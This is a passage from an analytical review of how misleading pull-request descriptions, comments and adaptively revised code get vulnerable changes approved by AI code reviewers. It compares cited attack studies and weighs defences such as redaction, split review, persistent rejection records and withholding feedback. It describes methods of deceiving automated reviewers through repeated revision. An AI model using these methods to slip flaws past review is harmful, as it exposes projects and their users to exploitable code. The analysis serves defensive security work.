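Both sides can get most of what they want if separate passes look for separate problems. Suppose a web shop receives a pull request called "Speed up invoice downloads". The old code looked up each invoice by its number and the customer's number. The new code uses the invoice number alone to fetch it from a cache, a temporary store of earlier results, and keeps each copy for an hour. According to the description, repeat downloads get faster, corrected invoices still appear at once, and nothing else changes.

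| Pass | What the model receives | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stripped diff, trusted code and the shop's privacy policy | Customers can now fetch each other's invoices |
| Correctness | The same material, plus the submitter's text | A corrected invoice can stay hidden for an hour |
| Comparison | Diff and submitter's text | The description does not mention that the customer's number is gone |

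The security pass doesn't need to be given the purpose of the change, which is speed, but it does need the policy, because some shops might publish their invoices. The correctness pass needs the description, because an hour's delay would be acceptable if nobody had promised otherwise. The comparison shows that the customer number is missing even if the security pass didn't catch it.

Suppose the submitter adds that the page calling this code already checks the customer. The submitter has declared the change, so the comparison may find nothing, and the correctness pass may accept the explanation. The security finding stays, as it would under the add-only rule. If the claim is true, that finding is a false alarm, and someone has to check the calling code to clear it.

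Code-first review with an add-only rule would also keep complaints about behaviour that the submitter intended. The split design protects only the security findings and lets the text prevent false alarms about ordinary behaviour. This requires ordinary software to label each finding by the pass that produced it. If a model that has read the description could reclassify the invoice problem as a correctness problem, the description could still remove it.

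The design requires three calls, and each adds false alarms. If each call wrongly objects to 5% of good changes and the errors are independent, the three together block about 14% of good changes. A project could reduce this by letting the comparison block a merge only when an undeclared change affects something sensitive, such as permissions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would vary the text while keeping the code the same. It could start with real changes that introduced vulnerabilities the projects discovered later. The original descriptions of these changes show what sincere but mistaken submitters write. Each change also needs a counterpart that does the same job without the flaw.

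The researchers would then give the reviewer every version with no description, with an honest one, with a misleading one and with an irrelevant one of similar length. The irrelevant description would separate the effect of the information from the effect of a longer input. For the vulnerable versions, the honest description should be the sincere original, because one that disclosed the flaw would make the test too easy. The researchers would run each combination several times under three designs (all text, full redaction and the split review). They would record detection, false positives, ordinary bugs found, and whether the reviewer named the real flaw.

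The sample would have to be larger than in most of the studies so far. Suppose that, out of all vulnerable changes, adding an honest description makes the reviewer catch 10% that it missed without the description and miss 5% that it caught without it. Detecting this net gain of five percentage points with 80% power at the usual 0.05 significance threshold would take about 470 vulnerable changes. Thornton used 100 samples, and Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction on 32 vulnerabilities.

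The results would also show when removal pays off in the security pass. Let g be the detection that honest text adds and l the detection that misleading text takes away, both in percentage points and at the same false positive rate. Removing the text finds more vulnerabilities if the share of vulnerable changes that come with misleading text is greater than

g / (g + l)

If honest text added 2 points and misleading text took away 16, removing the text would be better once more than one in nine vulnerable changes had misleading text. That share covers only vulnerable changes, so honest pull requests without a vulnerability don't affect it, however many a project receives. A sincere but mistaken assurance counts as misleading text if it misleads the reviewer.

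## Whether a defence holds when the submitter can revise and try again

Honest contributors revise a rejected pull request in response to the reviewer's objections and submit it again. A dishonest contributor can do the same until a version gets through, so a defence that stops the first version may fail against a later one.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers prepare misleading texts in advance and count how often these fool the reviewer. In an adaptive test, they search for a text that gets past this reviewer with its defence on, usually by revising after each rejection. The fixed test estimates how well an average text does, while the adaptive test estimates how well a submitter's best text would do after a given number of tries.

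More tries help even a submitter who learns nothing from them. If each version has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each version has a 5% chance of succeeding (p = 5%), at least one of ten versions would succeed about 40% of the time. A submitter who learns from each rejection also raises p.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model). Most of the defences had let almost nothing through in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, the marking technique described earlier, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. These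 figures don't transfer to biasing text, which contains no instructions, and Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources. Their main demand still applies, which is that a test should assume that the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it.

Two studies each tested both fixed and revised text on the same code reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues first tried fixed templates, in 264 tests. Claude Code still rejected all 16 changes it had rejected with plain text. CodeRabbit approved one of the 13 it had rejected, then rejected that one in all five repeat reviews. Revising the text after each rejection got 32 of the 33 changes past the same two products. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that one fixed comment misled their four detectors on 3% to 17% of the flaws, while revised comments misled them on more than 90%.

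Neither comparison isolates the effect of revising. In one study, the fixed comment was tried once on each flaw, while the revised comments were allowed up to 60 tries. In the other, text a model had written for the specific change won approval for 15 of the 33 before any revision, so fitting the text to the code matters too.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies may disagree about how easily text misleads a reviewer partly because some test fixed text and others let the submitter revise it. Thornton found no significant effect, but wrote the comments only once and states that the experiment did not model a submitter who refines them against a known target. The null result is therefore compatible with the high success rates of revised text.

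That can't be the whole explanation, because the metadata in Shahriar and colleagues' simulated pipeline was also fixed, and evasion rates were still high. Adaptive text can also do badly. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the study of mismatched descriptions discussed above, tested 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 repositories. The reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. Both models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. Each method had at most five reviews per vulnerability, and an attempt succeeded only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit worked on the approved code.

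When the submitter revised only the title and description, Sonnet 5 approved 13 of the 159 changes (8.2%) and GPT-5.5 approved 2 (1.3%). Each model approved two changes with revised comments. In a separate condition of the same study, Sonnet 5 approved 10 changes on first submission with a neutral description, so some of the 13 approvals may be ordinary misses unrelated to the text.

All 17 successes against Claude Code in the earlier study came within four revisions, so the limit of five reviews does not explain why this result differs from that study's 32 out of 33. This time the models were newer, and the submitter did not change the commit message or comments. The reviewers could also run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had not allowed.

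GPT-5.5's approval rate varied greatly with the set-up, even when the text was fixed. Gong and colleagues submitted each change with five ready-made kinds of description from Melo and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 approved 2 of the 159. In the original benchmark, it approved far more, with rejection rates as low as roughly 70%, depending on the description. But that benchmark used preselected, harder changes and a prompt that did not mention security, and the reviewer could not run anything.

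### The tests behind each defence

The table lists the main defences and the kind of submitter each was tested against. "Fixed" means the misleading text did not change in response to the defence.

| Defence | Tested against | Sample | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger warning (Shahriar and colleagues) | Fixed metadata | Vulnerable code that each model had detected | Eight, December 2024 to February 2026 | Evasion 5.9% to 88.5%, depending on the model |
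| Warning about comments (Thornton) | Fixed comments | 100 short programs | Five commercial models, February 2026 | New misses fell from 14 to 4 |
| Stripping, double review, static analyser, flagging comments (Thornton) | Fixed comments | The same programs | Four of those models | Detection 93.2% to 96.9%, against 92.5% undefended |
| General or code-first instruction (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Comments revised against the defence | 125 C/C++ functions | Four detectors on models from 2024 and 2025 | Evasion 42.3% to 100% |
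| Separate code-only analysis (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Comments revised against the defence | The same functions | The same detectors | Evasion 0% to 96.2% |
| Comment screening (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Comments prepared against undefended detectors | The same functions | The same detectors | 0.4% to 2.8% got past the screen |
| Full redaction (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | Text prepared against undefended reviewers | 33 reversed security fixes | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models, CodeRabbit | Approvals fell from 32 to 4, as with plain text |
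| Sanitiser (Sun and colleagues) | Strings inserted in advance | 5,000 C/C++ functions | Three models from 2024 | Evasion fell to 0% through comments, stayed the same through names |
| Claim verification (Liu and Gao) | Fixed false notes | 141 vulnerable functions | deepseek-chat, qwen-plus | Detection rose by 12 and 6 points, the second not significant |
| Five stricter reviews (Gong and colleagues) | Code revised against the defence | 33 changes that had beaten an ordinary review | Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 | Caught 18 to 29 |

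None of these studies tested an add-only rule, a split review or a second model against a submitter who adapts.

Two of the best results in the table, for full redaction and comment screening, come from texts that researchers had prepared against undefended reviewers. This limitation matters much more for screening than for redaction, because the screen is a language model and a submitter could revise a comment until the screen lets it through. The same limitation applies to claim verification, where Liu and Gao generated the false notes by a fixed procedure and never revised them against the checker.

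Full redaction deletes the submitter's text, so revising that text can't help, but how a submitter would use the names and structure of the code remains an open question. Redacting only the description doesn't give the same guarantee, because the submitter can move the persuasion into the comments or the commit message.

### Repeated reviews of the same change

A submitter who can't improve the text might still resubmit the same change and hope the reviewer approves it by chance. How often this works depends on how the reviewer's mistakes are distributed. The repeat reviews by Alexopoulos and colleagues, mentioned above, can show that distribution.

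Claude Code reviewed 16 plainly described harmful changes ten times each and gave its approval in 7 of the 160 reviews, or 4.4%. If every review were an independent draw with that probability, the share of changes with at least one approval in ten reviews would be

1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰ ≈ 36%

If the seven approvals had been spread at random over the 160 reviews, they would typically have fallen on about six of the 16 changes. Only two changes had any approvals, and the other 14 were rejected every time. A random spread would put all seven approvals on two or fewer changes about once in 50,000 times.

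CodeRabbit's results have the same pattern. It approved the change in 11 of 130 reviews. If those approvals had fallen at random, we would expect seven or eight of the 13 changes to have at least one, but again only two did.

Verdicts are therefore mostly stable, and the average combines two very different groups. Resubmitting achieved nothing for most changes, but Claude Code's two doubtful changes were approved 7 times in 20 (35%). At that rate, a submitter with three tries would succeed about 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³).

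Writing a fresh text each time works somewhat better than resubmitting the old one, but evidently less well than revising in response to the reviewer's objections. Alexopoulos and colleagues took nine changes that Claude Code had rejected with a first persuasive text and eight that CodeRabbit had, and generated ten new texts for each without using any feedback. Claude Code approved 13 of 90, covering four of its nine changes, and CodeRabbit approved 3 of 80, covering three of its eight. None of these texts was approved again in all five repeat reviews. Revising in response to feedback had succeeded on all 17 changes, and across all the successful texts, the approvals held in 76% of repeat reviews for Claude Code and 66% for CodeRabbit.

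### How much the reviewer's explanation helps

Gong and colleagues varied the feedback directly. In their main condition, the submitter left the text unchanged and revised the code, fixing what the reviewer had objected to while keeping the vulnerability exploitable another way. Sonnet 5 reviewed 159 changes, and the table shows how many it approved within five reviews.

| Feedback to the submitter | Approved and still exploitable | Share |
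|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 | 11.9% |
| Verdict and location | 25 | 15.7% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 | 20.8% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Ten of the 33 successes came on the first submission, before the submitter had received any feedback, so feedback can account for at most 23.

The size of the effect is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Every change that succeeded with a bare verdict also succeeded with full feedback, which is surprising given how much results varied elsewhere in the study. For example, when the submitter could also reply to the reviewer, 16 of the 33 changes that had succeeded earlier failed, and 19 others succeeded. The verdict-only condition used about 113 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 826 million for full feedback, although its lower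 success rate should have led to more rounds of review. Perhaps the conditions shared some runs.

With full feedback, GPT-5.5 approved 25 of the 159 changes (15.7%), so against both models, revising the code was far more effective than revising the text. No defence that acts only on the submitter's text can prevent this, because the deception is in the code.

Still, success against Sonnet 5 rose from 20.8% to 44.0% when the submitter could revise the title and description and reply in the review thread, as well as revise the code. Adding only the description raised it to 25.8% and adding only the replies raised it to 22.6%, but neither increase was significant. A redaction pipeline should therefore withhold the submitter's replies as well as the original text. Perfect redaction might bring success back down to about 20.8%, but Gong and colleagues did not test this.

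### Stricter reviews against revised code

Gong and colleagues then ran five stricter kinds of review on the 33 changes that had got past the ordinary review. The submitter still received full feedback and could adapt to each kind of review. Four used Sonnet 5, and the fifth replaced it with Fable 5.1. The costs are for reviewing the whole set.

| Review | Caught, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0, by selection | $12 |
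| Same prompt, with Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis, with confirmed findings blocking approval | 20 | $50 |
| Whole change inspected again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the revision removes the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Run a supplied exploit before approving | 29 | $73 |

The root-cause check costs about $1.58 per pull request, compared with $0.36 for the ordinary review. Few projects would find $1.58 prohibitive. Running a supplied exploit worked best, but it requires someone to know the flaw beforehand. It still missed four changes, for instance because the exploit did not cover every path or the necessary tools were missing.

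The ordinary review scores zero only because Gong and colleagues selected changes that had got past it and did not rerun it on them. A second run would have caught some by chance. Even in the conditions that gave the submitter extra ways to edit, the same reviewer stopped between 9 and 16 of these 33 changes. Compared with that range instead of zero, the root-cause check, which stopped 23, is still an improvement, but Fable 5.1, which stopped 18, may not be.

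Each of the 33 changes was caught by at least one of the five reviews, but the same variation makes this result hard to interpret. Gong and colleagues suggest combining complementary checks, which seems sensible, though five more runs of the ordinary review would also have caught more changes than a single run.

All the reviews, including the ordinary one, approved the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities. That is reassuring, but with only 33 fixes per review, a false rejection rate of up to about 9% could have gone unnoticed. The test did not include ordinary pull requests, which may contain unusual but safe code.

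### Limits on resubmission

A project could cap the number of versions it accepts, but the cap would have to be very low to stop many attacks. By the third review, Gong and colleagues' submitter had achieved 26 of its 33 successes with code alone, and 62 of its 70 with every channel open. Honest contributors often need several rounds too, so a cap of two or three would turn away good work.

Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that a submitter can also refine a pull request against a private copy of the review system, at less than $2 per attempt, and show the project only the final version. A cap on public submissions doesn't prevent this. It helps more if outsiders can't reproduce the reviewer, for instance because it uses private rules, but a project should not rely on those rules staying secret.

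Limits on automated requests may be easier to justify. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), an AI-generated trade article, reports that programs have been able to request Copilot reviews through GitHub's interfaces since 2 October, so a script could run the whole review and revision cycle. A daily limit for new contributors would slow such a script without much affecting a person who revises by hand.

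### A record of rejected versions

It may be better to make rejections persist than to limit the number of tries. Once the AI reviewer had rejected a change on security grounds, a person would have to decide, even if the AI approved a later version. This extends the add-only rule from two calls on one version to all versions of a change. Claude Code's two doubtful changes would then have had one chance of about 35%, however often the submitter tried.

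In Gong and colleagues' main experiment, the ordinary reviewer rejected 23 of the 33 eventually successful changes at least once. A rule that sent any change with a rejection to a person would have sent all 23, as many as the root-cause check caught. The person might still have approved some of them, and a submitter who had tested versions in private would have left no rejections to record. The rule would also send people false alarms that a second review would have cleared, so the extra work it creates depends on how often the reviewer wrongly objects.

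The record should be tied to the code, because a submitter can close a pull request and open another, perhaps from a different account. A program could compare the files and lines that a new pull request changes with those in earlier rejected ones.

The content of the record also matters. Gong and colleagues' reviewer could read the earlier reviews and was told to verify that the submitter had resolved every concern. It often confirmed that the requested repair was there and approved the change without noticing that the vulnerability remained. A record that contains only "add this check" makes that mistake more likely. The record should specify what an attacker must not be able to do, so that the next review can test for that. Even the root-cause check went wrong when it focused on the wrong property. In one case it looked for unauthorised changes to shared objects, but the flaw was a runaway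 recursion that crashed the program.

Reviewing each new version twice could use the record without letting it narrow the search. One call would see only the current code, and another would check the old findings. The program would keep both calls' findings and leave out the submitter's replies.

### Less detailed feedback

The remaining option is to tell the submitter less. Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding locations and explanations once a security issue appears.

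Withholding feedback would also hurt honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment called SWE-Review, in which coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. When the agents saw only the verdict, 8% of the revised patches solved the problem, compared with 21% when they were given an explanation. Withholding the explanation therefore prevents 13 successful repairs per 100 honest attempts. Judging by the figures above, withholding both the location and the explanation prevents about 9 successes per 100 malicious attempts.

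The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they give a rough idea of when short answers are worthwhile. If one rejected submitter in a hundred is malicious, a merged vulnerability has to do about 145 times as much harm as a failed repair for short answers to be worthwhile (99 × 13 ÷ 8.9). If one in five is malicious, the ratio falls to about 6. Short answers are therefore hard to justify as a blanket policy for most projects, but much easier to justify when limited to security findings on changes from unknown contributors.

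Reviews can leave out some details that honest contributors rarely need, such as the searches run to check the code. CodeRabbit's reviews disclosed these searches, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this helped a submitter pass them without fixing anything.

A reviewer that withholds its explanation from the submitter can still send the location, the reasoning and any failing test to the maintainers. The maintainers need these details to judge the finding, and can pass them on to a contributor they trust. On a public project this requires a private channel, because the submitter can read the pull request's comments.
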